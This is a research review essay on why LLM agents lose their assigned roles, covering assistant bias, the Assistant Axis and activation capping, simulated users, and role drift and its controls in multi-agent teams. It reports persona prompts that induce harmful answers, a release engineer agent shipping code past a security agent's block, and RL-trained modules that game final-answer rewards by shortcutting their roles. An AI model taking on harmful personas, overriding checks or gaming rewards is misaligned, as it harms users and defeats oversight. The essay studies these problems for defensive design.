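When an agent's system prompt loses influence, the agent will most likely write the way it learned to in training. Developers train chat models to be one character, a polite assistant that answers questions and finishes tasks. On this account, a model given any other role tends to return to that character, a tendency that Jeong and colleagues call "assistant bias". Fading attention could make the problem worse by weakening the prompt's influence, but the tendency could also affect the very first reply.

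If this explanation is right, agents in user-like roles, such as customers, should fail more often than agents in assistant-like roles. Agents that drift should become more helpful and cooperative. Longer reasoning should make little difference, because the same trained model does the reasoning.

### Which roles fail, and in which direction

In the Salesforce negotiations, agents playing customers echoed more than agents playing sellers. Simple copying would not predict this difference, since a hotel's agent could pick up a customer's way of talking just as easily. Most models also echoed least in supply negotiations, where both agents represent businesses. But most models never echoed as patients, who are as much users as customers are, so a user-like role is not enough to cause the failure.

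The direction of drift often fits this explanation too. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who tend to be "cured" after a few turns of therapy. The fictional characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested also drifted toward each model's usual manner, in both their writing and their scores on a personality test.

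For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from a customer-service benchmark. The models were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, and when the service agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else instead of objecting.

However, models also drift away from the assistant character, as Ding and colleagues found in long coding sessions. Inserting a single exchange that reminded the model of its identity and showed the intended kind of answer brought nearly all the models they measured back to their usual manner. Control exchanges suggested that this reset the models' style in general, so it is weak evidence for a pull toward the assistant in particular.

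Reasoning made little difference in the Salesforce study, and Jeong and colleagues found the same in a different task. They had Qwen 3.5 9B play a confused math student and rated its similarity to real students from 1 to 5. It scored 2.61 without step-by-step reasoning and 2.57 with it. Adding a profile of the particular student raised the score with reasoning to 3.43. Part of the problem was therefore that the model lacked information about whom to imitate, which is different from being pulled out of a role. The prediction that reasoning won't help is also the least informative of the three, since a faded or unclear prompt would give the model little to reason from and so produce the same result.

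### Finding the assistant inside the model

Behavior alone can't show whether a default character is influencing an agent. In *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues looked for such a character in the internal states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They sought the direction that separates the assistant from other characters, where a direction is a pattern of changes to the numbers that make up a model's state.

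They began with 275 roles, such as reviewer, pirate and ghost. Five system prompts per role and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers for each. Another model checked whether each answer really played the role, and the researchers averaged the internal states over the answers that did. They also averaged the states for answers the model gave as its normal self. If *a* is the average for the assistant and *r* is the average over all the fully played roles, the Assistant Axis is

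*v* = *a* − *r*

Any two groups of answers would give some direction, so this calculation doesn't show that the axis is important. Better evidence comes from a separate analysis, which searched for the pattern that accounts for the most variation among the roles without using the assistant's answers. That pattern was similar to the axis in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators were near the assistant's end, and ghosts, bards and hermits were far from it. Common agent roles such as planner and verifier are probably close to the assistant too, so a pull toward the default would disturb them less than it would disturb a role such as a difficult customer.

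Lu and colleagues then shifted the models' states along the axis. When Qwen was prompted to be a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After the researchers pushed its state away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The assistant default had apparently kept it from fully adopting its assigned identity. Pushing further made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style, so moving away from the assistant doesn't reliably lead to the role in the prompt.

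Some form of this direction exists before assistant training. When the researchers steered base models toward the assistant end of it, the models more often described themselves as having supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant. The trained assistant seems to build on helpful human characters that the model had already learned from its pretraining text.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) used a similar axis to measure the effects of individual features, which are smaller components of a model's internal state. Strengthening or weakening some of them moved the model between the assistant and role-play, even after the researchers subtracted the movement due to the features' overlap with the axis. This suggests that the two modes work against each other inside the model.

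### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tracked the models' positions during conversations with simulated users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects and gave the models no system prompt. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant's end, while therapy and philosophy moved them away from it.

The content of the user's latest message mattered most, explaining 53 to 77 percent of the variation in how close the model's next reply was to the assistant character across 15,000 messages. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model close to the assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands to describe its inner experience and requests to write in a particular literary voice moved it away. These results are more consistent with the model responding to each new message than with it drifting steadily in one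 direction, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

In one conversation, requests for help drew the model Qwen out of an assigned role. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's internal state gradually returned to the assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

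Something similar may happen when two agents talk. In CAMEL, questions from the assistant could contribute to role flipping, because a question invites the other agent to answer as an assistant would. A pull toward the assistant character would also explain why playing HAL 9000 is harder when the user wants a recipe. But Lu and colleagues did not test pairs of role-playing agents, so the connection is a guess.

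### Holding a model near the assistant

To keep models from drifting into harmful characters, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which prevents the internal state from moving too far from the assistant's end of the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the state at one layer, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the state's position along the axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5 and the state is at 3, the formula adds 2*v* and moves it to 5. A state at 7 stays where it is. Unlike a constant push, capping therefore doesn't change the state while the model is already acting as the assistant.

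The researchers applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by assigning the model a bad character. These prompts worked 65 to 89 percent of the time on the unmodified models, and capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent. It did not lower overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved them. But the researchers chose the best setting by comparing many on these same tests, so it might do worse on new ones. The three models either had no reasoning training or were run with reasoning switched off, and none was among the most capable models of its time.

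None of the four ability tests measures role-playing, the ability the cap is most likely to impair. The axis is the difference between the assistant and other characters, so a cap that keeps a model near the assistant end works against any role at the other end. In a repeat of the insider-trading conversation, the capped model still accepted the role of broker but suggested legal alternatives or refused. This is good for safety but would be a problem for a company that needs a simulated fraudster to test its bank's chatbot.

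Jeong and colleagues provide more direct evidence of this problem. They used their own direction, which separates the user's role from the assistant's, and had Qwen 3.5 9B write requests for help. Most of the 20 assistant-like traits they tested, such as being cooperative, pointed away from the user's role, though not strongly. A judge rated from 1 to 5 how much the requests resembled a real user's. The average was 1.51 when the researchers didn't push the model toward either role, 1.05 when they pushed it toward the assistant's, and 3.76 when they pushed it toward the user's.

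Pushing the model toward the user can make it less realistic. When it played a math student, the strongest push raised the share of messages that expressed doubt from 39 to 57 percent and the share with mistakes from 13 to 25 percent. For real students, the shares were 34 and 10 percent. The push also made the model more like users in general and less like the specific person it was playing. When the prompt described how a particular student wrote, the strongest push lowered overall similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20.

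### Models trained to play users

If assistant training pulls agents out of role, models without that training should stay in role better. Most studies can't test this. *Back in Style* (2026), a pilot study of simulated customers, used only models trained as helpful assistants, and it notes that its results cannot show whether that training limits how well a model can hold a persona.

Naous and colleagues could make the comparison because they trained their own models, called UserLMs. They used 344,000 of about 384,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT for training. GPT-4o summarized what each person wanted, leaving out the details so that the new model would not copy them. The model learned to write each of the person's messages from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply.

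| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the user's role when the assistant asked for the answer | 39% | 80% | 94% |
| Kept to its original request when the assistant suggested another | 71% | 89% | 95% |
| Ended conversations where the real user did (score out of 100) | 1 | 15 | 64 |

The last row is relevant to courtesy loops. The researchers told every model that it could end the conversation, but the prompted assistants rarely did so at the right point. Assistant training appears not to teach models this part of the user's role.

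The researchers also trained UserLMs from both base models and assistant-trained versions. Those that started from base models were better at predicting what real users wrote. Among those that started from assistants, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of the default-assistant explanation, since the later training on users was the same. But it measures how well a model predicts users' words, and a model could improve at that without getting better at keeping a role.

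GPT-4o also solved fewer math and coding tasks when UserLM-8b played the user (57.4 percent) than when another copy of GPT-4o did (74.6 percent). Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. But UserLM-8b often added requirements that were not in the original task, and a simulator that needlessly confused the assistant would also lower the score.

UserLM-8b did less well when simulators were compared with real people. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behavior, task outcomes and feedback into a score from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, the best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) scored 76.0, and UserLM-8b scored 62.0. Its small size doesn't fully explain the low score, because the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary assistant model, scored 69.5. UserLM-8b did especially badly on how it shared information, possibly because it had learned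 from vague summaries, while these customers had to convey specific details about flights and orders.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the 100-point score doesn't count role flips. UserLM-8b could remain a user throughout and still be a poor match for these customers. Training on the user's side seems to keep a model in the role without teaching it to play a particular person. Better assistants aren't reliably better at playing users either. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable GPT models simulated people more faithfully, but the relationship was unreliable in other model families.

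### The effect of the message label

A finding in Østerbye's manuscript *The Turn-Taking Assumption* suggests that the labels in the chat format may matter as much as the trained character. In the experiment, from December 2025, the messages gave two values, "aaa is 2" and "bbb is 3", and asked for the sum. Østerbye changed only who appeared to have written the messages. He ran each version seven times on each of 28 models, for 196 runs per version.

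| Labels on the messages | Correct | Wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages, with "OK" from the assistant in between | 188 | 8 | 0 |
| All "user" | 177 | 10 | 9 |
| All "assistant" | 0 | 196 | 0 |
| All "assistant", then "?" from the user | 182 | 7 | 7 |

According to the manuscript, the models repeated the last message when every message was labeled "assistant". Adding a single question mark from the user completely stopped the repetition in 26 of the 28 models. Taken at face value, this means a model's helpfulness depends on seeing a user's message, and an instruction under the wrong label may have no effect.

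There are reasons to be careful with Østerbye's results. AI models wrote the manuscript's text from them, and the manuscript proposes no mechanism and prints only pass-or-fail tables, not the models' replies. One model returned an error in every run of the "all user" and question-mark versions, but in none of the "all assistant" runs. This could happen if the test program sometimes returned the last assistant message in the history instead of a new reply, which would also explain why 28 very different models all failed in the same way. Repeating the test with other software would settle whether it did.

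Even if the effect is real, most role-playing frameworks avoid it because they give each agent its partner's messages under the "user" label. The systems at risk are those that copy a shared history to every agent and label all of it "assistant".

### Rewarding a consistent persona

Training can also work on a model that is already an assistant. Abdulhai and colleagues trained the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B to play a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient in therapy. Their prompts already reminded the model of its role before every message, and the software regenerated messages in which an agent forgot its role. The model still contradicted its persona, so they turned to reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write messages that earn a high score.

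They defined three measures of consistency, each using a larger Llama model as a judge, *J*, which gives 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. *P* is the persona, *r*ₜ is the agent's message at turn *t*, and *T* is the number of messages.

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of messages that fit the persona: (1/*T*) Σ *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ). If 2 of a patient's 10 messages contradict its description, the score is 0.8.
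- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of messages, after the first, that contradict nothing the agent said earlier. A conflict with any one earlier message is enough for a 0.
- **Q&A consistency** uses multiple-choice questions about the persona. The agent answers them after each turn, and the score is the share of answers that match the persona.

The measures can give conflicting results. A patient who claims to love parties in every message is consistent from line to line but contradicts a persona that avoids crowds.

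The researchers used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward because it matched human judgment well and took less computation. The judge scored each message the simulated user wrote, and the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusted the model in small steps toward higher-scoring messages. The other agent in the conversation did not change. Training used about 39,000 lines of dialogue.

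Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5 percent for the chat partner, 20.6 percent for the student and 37.6 percent for the patient. If these gains are measured from the untrained model's published averages of 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66, the trained model reached about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. It did better than models trained on examples or on a fixed set of good and bad messages, and its consistency stayed high in conversations of up to 60 lines.

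These gains show that the assistant character isn't fixed, since the model had already gone through assistant training. They don't show that the assistant character caused the original lapses. Before the further training, two other small models, from Google and Mistral, were more consistent as friendly chat partners than as patients, as expected if the assistant character pulls agents out of role. Llama was slightly less consistent as a chat partner than as a patient, even though a chat partner is much closer to an assistant.

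The gains may also overstate how well the model plays its part, because the reward and the main test are the same measure. The judge reads each message on its own and looks for contradictions with the persona. A student who only writes "That makes sense, thanks" contradicts almost nothing, so a model could score well by saying little. People who read 10 of the trained model's conversations also found them more consistent, which is some reassurance. But the measure treats a persona as permanent, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge, so a patient who gradually improves during good therapy could lose as much reward as one who recovers after the first kind remark.

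## Do specialists in larger teams keep to their specialty?

Most of the failures described so far involved two agents. A larger team might have a planner, a retriever that finds evidence, a verifier that checks it and an executor that acts on the result. Each agent could slip into several jobs besides its own. Researchers call it role drift when an agent starts doing another agent's job, as when a verifier begins to plan.

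Role drift among specialists can be harder to spot than an agent playing a customer that talks like hotel staff. A verifier that drifts into planning may write a good plan, so its message looks wrong only if the reader remembers that the verifier wrote it.

### How common is role drift?

Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems, in 2025. It covers more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven frameworks. One of its 14 kinds of failure is "disobey role specification", which means an agent acts outside its designated role. The standard example comes from ChatDev, a framework modeled on a software company, where the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes did the chief executive's job by setting the product's vision and making final decisions.

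In the latest revision of MAST, role violations account for only 1.5 percent of failures. Repeated steps account for 15.7 percent, and 12.4 percent are failures to recognize that a task is complete, a category that would include many courtesy loops.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that investigate computer outages, presents the same figures as rates for its own agents. All 14 percentages are identical to MAST's, so they almost certainly describe MAST's data. The study's agents also worked alone, so they had no colleague's job to take over. The study's own counts do confirm that repeated steps are common, with 86 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash.

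Role violations make up 1.5 percent of all failures in MAST, not 1.5 percent of all runs. If the average run had three failures, up to 4.5 percent of runs could contain a role violation. The figure also depends on which label a failure gets. A verifier that starts planning and lets a bug through could be labeled "disobey role specification" or "incorrect verification". *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that model judges can disagree about such fine distinctions even with the same inputs and definitions.

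Cemri and colleagues also tested whether clearer roles would help ChatDev. They rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent could end a discussion and the verifiers had more specific duties. Success on a set of programming tasks rose from 25 to 34.4 percent. These percentages fit a set of 32 tasks, which would make the gain three tasks, so chance could explain it. The new prompts also changed several things at once, and better instructions for checking code could help even if no agent had been leaving its role.

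*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much more alarming figures, but they come from a simulation of 847 workflows that projected how far performance would fall as the agents drifted. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they don't show how often real agents drift, although the paper's discussion of its limitations sometimes reads as if Rath had observed real systems.

The paper also proposes an Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures. One of them, role adherence, could be useful because it needs no judge. It is the mutual information between agents and types of task, or how much knowing which agent did a task reveals about the type of task:

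*I*(*A*; *K*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *k*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *k*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*k*))]

Here *p*(*a*, *k*) is the share of all work that consists of agent *a* doing a task of type *k*. If three agents do equal amounts of work and each does only its own type, the score is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If they share every type equally, the score is 0.

However, the score would stay the same if the planner and the verifier completely swapped jobs, because each would still do only one type of task. The measure also counts for only a twelfth of the index (a third of a category weighted at 0.25). If everything else were perfect, a total loss of specialization would lower the index from 1 to about 0.92, well above the alarm threshold of 0.75.

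### Specialists without work

Specialists can also keep to their roles but contribute nothing because no other agent asks for their help. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had private documents, tools or permissions, so no agent could complete the task alone.

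The lead agents could look up their colleagues in a directory, but they often contacted nobody unless the task description named the colleague who had the missing material. In an antitrust case, one lead agent described an expert's report as "not provided", although a colleague it had never contacted had it. Other lead agents wrote their documents without the missing material.

Agents also accepted one another's factual claims. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source on its own initiative to check what another agent had said. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automatic labels and make no claims about how often most failures occur, so they may have missed some checks. But designers can't assume that agents will verify one another's work just because there are several of them.

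### Personas in group discussions

An agent in a group can lose its persona as well as its function. *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) studied groups of five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents with assigned nationalities as they discussed international relations. Each agent first answered a survey question in private. The researchers excluded agents whose answers didn't fit real survey results for their country. The group then discussed the question, with a manager agent choosing who spoke next, and each agent answered again in private.

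Some groups had instructions to collaborate, while others had instructions to debate, stand firm in their beliefs and maintain their personas. The debate instructions seem to have made agents less consistent in their personas. Agents claimed a nationality other than their own in 3.12 percent of debate messages, compared with 0.26 percent in collaboration. This usually happened right after another agent mentioned a country that nobody in the group represented.

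The researchers found these cases by searching for phrases such as "As an X agent" with the wrong nationality. The search would miss an agent that argued for another country without saying so, so the true rates could be higher. The search could also exaggerate the difference between the two settings, because agents defending a position may state their nationality more often and so have more chances to get it wrong.

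The agents' opinions were unstable too. After a debate, 15.59 percent of the private answers matched neither the agent's original answer nor anything an agent had said in the discussion, compared with 8.85 percent after collaboration. Some of this may be randomness, because even when all five agents had started with the same opinion, about 29 percent gave a different one after the debate. Asking each agent twice without a discussion in between would show how much of the change the discussion caused.

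Debate instructions did make the first speaker change its opinion less often than in collaboration. But in both settings, some first speakers abandoned their private answer before anyone else had spoken, knowing only who the others were. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that a model does not clearly separate its own identity from the others in its context, so each one mentioned can shift its answer toward that identity.

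Agents built on newer models than GPT-3.5 Turbo still give in to the group too easily. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,211 failed debates among open models, including GPT-OSS-120B. The agents had agreed too early in 71 percent of the failed debates, compared with 20 percent of a sample of successful ones. Groups also often suppressed a correct answer that only a minority held.

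Pitre and colleagues then compared teams that differed in only one respect. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures, nor did increasing the team from three agents to seven. Access to a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions that required combining several facts.

This suggests that it isn't always worth keeping agents in their roles. In a debate, every agent works on the same question, so the team may lose little if a critic starts proposing answers. A software team with only one verifier has more to lose if that agent stops verifying. The comparison tested whether assigning roles helps, but the agents may not have kept their assigned roles.

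### Role contracts

In *ATC*, Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) tried to stop role drift in teams where each agent has a separate function. Their system, Agent Trajectory Control, checks every message and rewrites it before it enters the shared conversation. The aim is to correct role drift, such as a verifier writing a plan, before the other agents read the message and act on it.

Each role has a contract that lists required and prohibited behaviors. For example, an executor's contract might prohibit marking a request as approved. The designer also lists the speech acts the role may use, such as asking, verifying or delegating, and provides examples of messages that suit the role.

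ATC uses a small language model to convert each message into a list of numbers, *z*, that represents what the message does. It converts each role's description and examples the same way to get a "role space", a set of directions typical of that role. It then calculates four scores. To test whether the scores could detect drift, Maliha and colleagues labeled messages from two benchmarks as stable or drifted and compared the average scores of the two groups.

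| Part of the score | What it measures | Weight | Stable messages | Drifted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | How much of *z* lies outside the agent's own role space | 1 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Leakage | How much of *z* lies inside the other agents' role spaces | 1 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Speech acts | How strongly the message shows speech acts the role may not use | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Contract | Prohibited behaviors present plus required behaviors missing | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

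The weighted sum is the message's role-drift energy, *E*. For the average drifted message, it is

*E* = 0.57 + 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.31 ≈ 1.47

and for the average stable message it is 0.36.

Next, ATC calculates a target for the rewrite. The target is the point *z*′ in the agent's own role space that minimizes

‖*z*′ − *z*‖² + *λ*‖*Qz*′‖²

The first term keeps the target close to the original message. In the second, *Q* picks out the part of *z*′ that overlaps with other roles, and *λ* controls how strongly the term discourages that overlap. The researchers set *λ* to 0.5.

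Suppose a verifier's role space has two independent directions: checking evidence, which no other role shares, and reasoning, which every role needs. If a message has a value of 0.6 on each, the target keeps checking at 0.6 and lowers reasoning to 0.4 (0.6 / 1.5). A much larger *λ* would remove nearly all the reasoning. The team did worse when the researchers banned overlap completely than when they used the milder penalty.

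A language model then rewrites the message to fit the role. When the model accepts only text, the rewrite is another call with instructions to stay within the role, and it is unclear how the target, a list of numbers, guides that call. ATC also scores the new version for remaining drift, but the published procedure releases it whatever the score.

In one example, a memory-writer, whose job is to record information, recommended option B to the user because it was cheaper. ATC changed this to a note that option B had the lowest cost. An executor that was about to mark a request as approved instead said it had to wait for the memory-writer and the verifier.

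The rewritten verifier message is less reassuring. The verifier had started assigning tasks to other agents, and in the rewrite it instead says that it "will check" the plan and the evidence. This fits its role but is only a promise to do the work. Unless the check follows in a later message, the rewrite has replaced role drift with a flake reply.

### Do agents drift toward one another's roles?

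Maliha and colleagues conclude that when agents drift from their own roles, they drift toward other roles. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.76 between deviation and leakage.

In the table, drifted messages averaged 0.39 higher than stable ones on deviation and 0.38 higher on leakage, so nearly all of the extra deviation could have gone into other roles' spaces. In a twelve-agent team, the other eleven roles cover at most 176 (11 × 16) of the 1,024 dimensions in the largest version of the encoder, or about 17 percent. If agents drifted in random directions, leakage would rise by only about 0.07 (0.17 × 0.39).

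Random directions are a weak baseline, however, because the other agents' example messages cover much of what anyone would say about the task, so almost any relevant message could fall partly in their spaces. The labels may also be circular. The researchers define role drift as exercising authority that belongs to another role, and if they used that definition to label messages as drifted, those messages would resemble other roles by construction. A better test would label messages as drifted whenever they fail to do the agent's own job, then count how many of them do another agent's job.

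### Results with twelve agents

The main experiments compared ATC with several other methods on three benchmarks. The hardest setting had twelve agents from at least five model families. The results below are for EntCollabBench, a benchmark of office workflows in which agents have different permissions and some actions need approval. Role consistency is the percentage of messages that an automatic judge rated as suitable for the agent's role.

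| Method | Role consistency | Task success | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 67.4% | 59.2% | 12.4 | 24.3 s |
| Role field in every message | 72.6% | 62.9% | 12.6 | 24.8 s |
| Fixed order of work | 78.2% | 66.8% | 13.6 | 28.5 s |
| ATC | 93.5% | 76.4% | 15.2 | 32.4 s |

When only prompts defined the agents' roles, the judge found about a third of messages unsuitable for the agent's role. Adding a role field helped only a little, although it was the most successful remedy for echoing in the two-agent negotiations. A fixed order of work helped more, but it controls only when an agent writes, so a verifier can still produce a plan on its turn.

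Specialists seem to keep to their roles less consistently in larger and more varied teams. With prompts alone, role consistency was 72.6 percent for ten agents on the same model, 69.7 percent for ten agents on different models and 67.4 percent for the team of twelve. The team of twelve also had two new roles, a policy auditor and a domain specialist, so the number of agents may not be the cause of that last drop. With ATC, consistency stayed between 91 and 94 percent for teams of five to sixteen agents.

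Maliha and colleagues also created confusion, for example by asking an agent to do a colleague's job or by sending a correct result through an agent that had no authority to act on it. Task success fell by 15 to 19 percentage points with prompts alone and by only 4 to 8 points with ATC. These results are better evidence for the role checks than the main results, because the disruptions targeted the division of labor.

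### How far to trust the gains

The role-drift score is the weakest evidence for ATC. Maliha and colleagues designed the score, and ATC rewrites messages to bring them closer to its representation of the role, so a lower score mainly shows that the rewriting works as intended. On EntCollabBench, the average score was 0.11 with ATC and 0.29 with a fixed order of work.

A separate judge scores role consistency, but it is also automatic, and the researchers acknowledge that it could be biased. A message that opens with "I will check whether" sounds like a verifier's even if no check follows. Another reason for caution is that a single agent doing the whole task scored 65.8 percent, almost the same as the prompted team of twelve. It is unclear what role the judge expected an agent with no colleagues to keep.

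Task success is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a judgment about roles. It also improved on the other two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, the twelve-agent team solved 44.2 percent of the problems with ATC and 30.7 percent with prompts alone. Leading models working alone had already scored much higher in 2025, so the gains may not carry over to teams of stronger models.

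Higher task success also doesn't prove that keeping roles caused it. ATC revises every message, which might improve the work even if the instructions didn't mention roles. The experiments don't compare ATC with a model that simply revises each message to make it better. The closest comparison is a version of ATC without the penalty for overlapping with other roles, which reached 71.3 percent. The penalty therefore accounts for about 5 of the 17 points ATC gained over prompts, but even the version without it steered messages toward the agent's own role.

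ATC's reported averages were 15.2 model calls, 23 percent more than the 12.4 with prompts alone, and a 33 percent longer running time. These figures are hard to reconcile with the method. If ATC rewrites every message with another model call, the number of calls should roughly double, to about 25. The reported count may leave out some of the rewriting.

The token counts have a similar problem. The prompted team supposedly generated 116,000 tokens per task, but 12.4 calls limited to 512 tokens each could produce only about 6,300. A designer should measure token use on their own system before relying on these numbers.

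Twelve calls also amount to about one message per agent. The researchers justify ATC by pointing to drift over long conversations, but their main cost figures describe short ones. The prompted agents' low consistency is therefore probably due less to the system prompt losing influence than to unclear boundaries between twelve similar jobs. A critic, a verifier and a monitor all look for problems, and a judge could easily disagree with an agent about which role should handle a particular problem.

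ATC also sometimes removes something useful. For example, a retriever that notices a contradiction in its sources should probably mention it, even though finding contradictions is the verifier's job. In an audit of 100 messages where roles legitimately overlapped, the researchers found harmful corrections in 5.6 percent of cases, and in 18.4 percent with a *λ* of 2.

### Rules that don't need a judge

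An agent may do its job perfectly and still be unable to make the others act on its findings. In one of the software-release tasks that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, the security agent found a malicious package and replied "BLOCK", but the release engineer shipped the code anyway. The software running the agents would have had to refuse the release, because the security agent's message was already right and rewriting it would not have helped.

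*Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a system that checks what one agent passes to the next against a written contract, using fixed rules and no language model. If a pricing agent applies a 40 percent discount when the contract allows only 10, the software rejects the result before the invoicing agent sees it. The same input always gets the same verdict, which is an advantage over a model judge.

But a fixed rule can also make the same mistake every time. Elina tested Maat in six workflows with 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Maat stopped the work 94 times, and a review found that 35 of these stops were false alarms. When Elina counted a stop as failed work unless it could be traced to a confirmed error, the teams did worse with Maat than without it in four of the six workflows. Elina works for the company behind Maat and published these results as a correction to an earlier, more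 favorable version.

One of Maat's seven checks covers role adherence, but the experiments mainly tested other checks, such as whether prices and identities stayed consistent. Fixed rules can detect whether an executor changed a record without approval, because the change leaves a trace in the software, but they can't easily distinguish a verifier's criticism of the plan from a new plan.

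## Does training a team for correct answers make its members leave their roles?

Role contracts and fixed rules act on a team's messages while it works. Developers can also train the models to work together as a team. The simplest reward is for a correct final answer, but it can itself cause role drift.

Role prompts can divide the work fairly well without training. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compared teams with and without role instructions on difficult math problems. With the instructions, all the agents gave their own final answers in at most 12 percent of first rounds, because the planner usually left the answer to the executor. Without the instructions, they all did so in at least 84.6 percent. The prompt without roles also asked each agent for its best answer, which probably explains part of the gap.

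### A decomposer that answers its own questions

In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) studied how reinforcement learning affects a team when the reward depends only on the final answer. One of their two systems resembles a small piece of Christiano's decomposition hierarchy. A decomposer with 7 billion parameters splits a hard question into simpler ones, and a solver with only 0.5 billion answers them in order. The decomposer can read passages that contain the relevant facts, but its job is only to write the sub-questions, using "#1" to stand for the answer to the first one.

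One question asks for a county that borders the county where Imperial is located. A decomposer that kept to its role might ask which county Imperial is in, and then which other county borders #1. Instead, the decomposer asked three things:

1. Where is Imperial, Texas?
2. Which counties are near Pecos County, Texas?
3. Which other county borders Pecos County, Texas?

The agent that wrote the sub-questions had found in the passages that Imperial is in Pecos County and had put this into the second and third sub-questions, so the solver's answer to the first no longer mattered. The solver still had to find the final answer, Crockett County, so this case is milder than the one Cao and colleagues describe, in which the solver merely copies.

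In training, the decomposer tried each question four times. Suppose three attempts use "#1", the small solver answers wrongly, and each earns a reward of 0. The fourth attempt names Pecos County, the solver finds the right neighbor, and the reward is 1. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question, here 0.25, so it makes the fourth attempt more likely and the others less likely. This calculation does not depend on which model worked out where Imperial is.

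Over ten epochs (passes through the training questions), accuracy on 200 test questions rose from 24 to 55 percent, and the share of sub-questions that contained an answer rose from 14 to 60 percent. Judging by the Imperial example, this count includes answers to intermediate steps. Most of the increase came in a single epoch after the fourth, when the share tripled. The share grew by a factor of two to five in each of the three training runs.

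Cao and colleagues think a shortcut emerged at that point in training and quickly became established. However, the decomposer was already putting answers into 14 percent of its sub-questions before training, even though its prompt included an example of what not to write. Training seems to have made an existing behavior more common.

### A reader that stops following its evidence

The second system answers yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia. One model writes a search query, a fixed search program retrieves a passage, and another model, the reader, gives the answer. Both models have 3 billion parameters. The reader's prompt tells it to rely on the retrieved text and say when the text does not support an answer.

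Cao and colleagues tested whether the reader did this by altering the evidence. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California in the original passages, but Mount Diablo is in Nevada in the altered ones, so a reader that follows its evidence should change its answer from yes to no.

Before reinforcement learning, the reader gave the answer that the altered passages supported 86 percent of the time. Afterward, it did so 59 percent of the time according to the table of final results, or 54 percent according to the text. Cao and colleagues estimate that a reader that ignored the passages would score about 51 percent. The decline was gradual, unlike the decomposer's sudden change. The reader mainly made the search program's work less useful, rather than taking over another agent's job.

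Cao and colleagues conclude that the reader learned to answer from memory because the search program often returns a poor passage, and memory is safer than a poor passage. This can explain only part of the reader's behavior. Given an unrelated passage, the trained reader was correct 19 percent of the time. Guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the reader must usually have declined to answer, unless its answers from memory were less accurate than guesses.

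The reward may have encouraged guessing as much as remembering. A reader gets no credit for saying that the passage doesn't help, while a guess on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. This would also explain why the trained reader scored only 44.7 percent on those questions, which is below chance.

### Role utility and Role Anchor

Cao and colleagues also developed a way to preserve roles during training, called Role Anchor. It starts by measuring what the role prompt does to the model's predictions. The same model reads the same text so far, *h*, once with the role prompt, *s*ᵣ, and once with a neutral prompt, *s*₀, that leaves the role out. The role utility of a possible next token, *v*, is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

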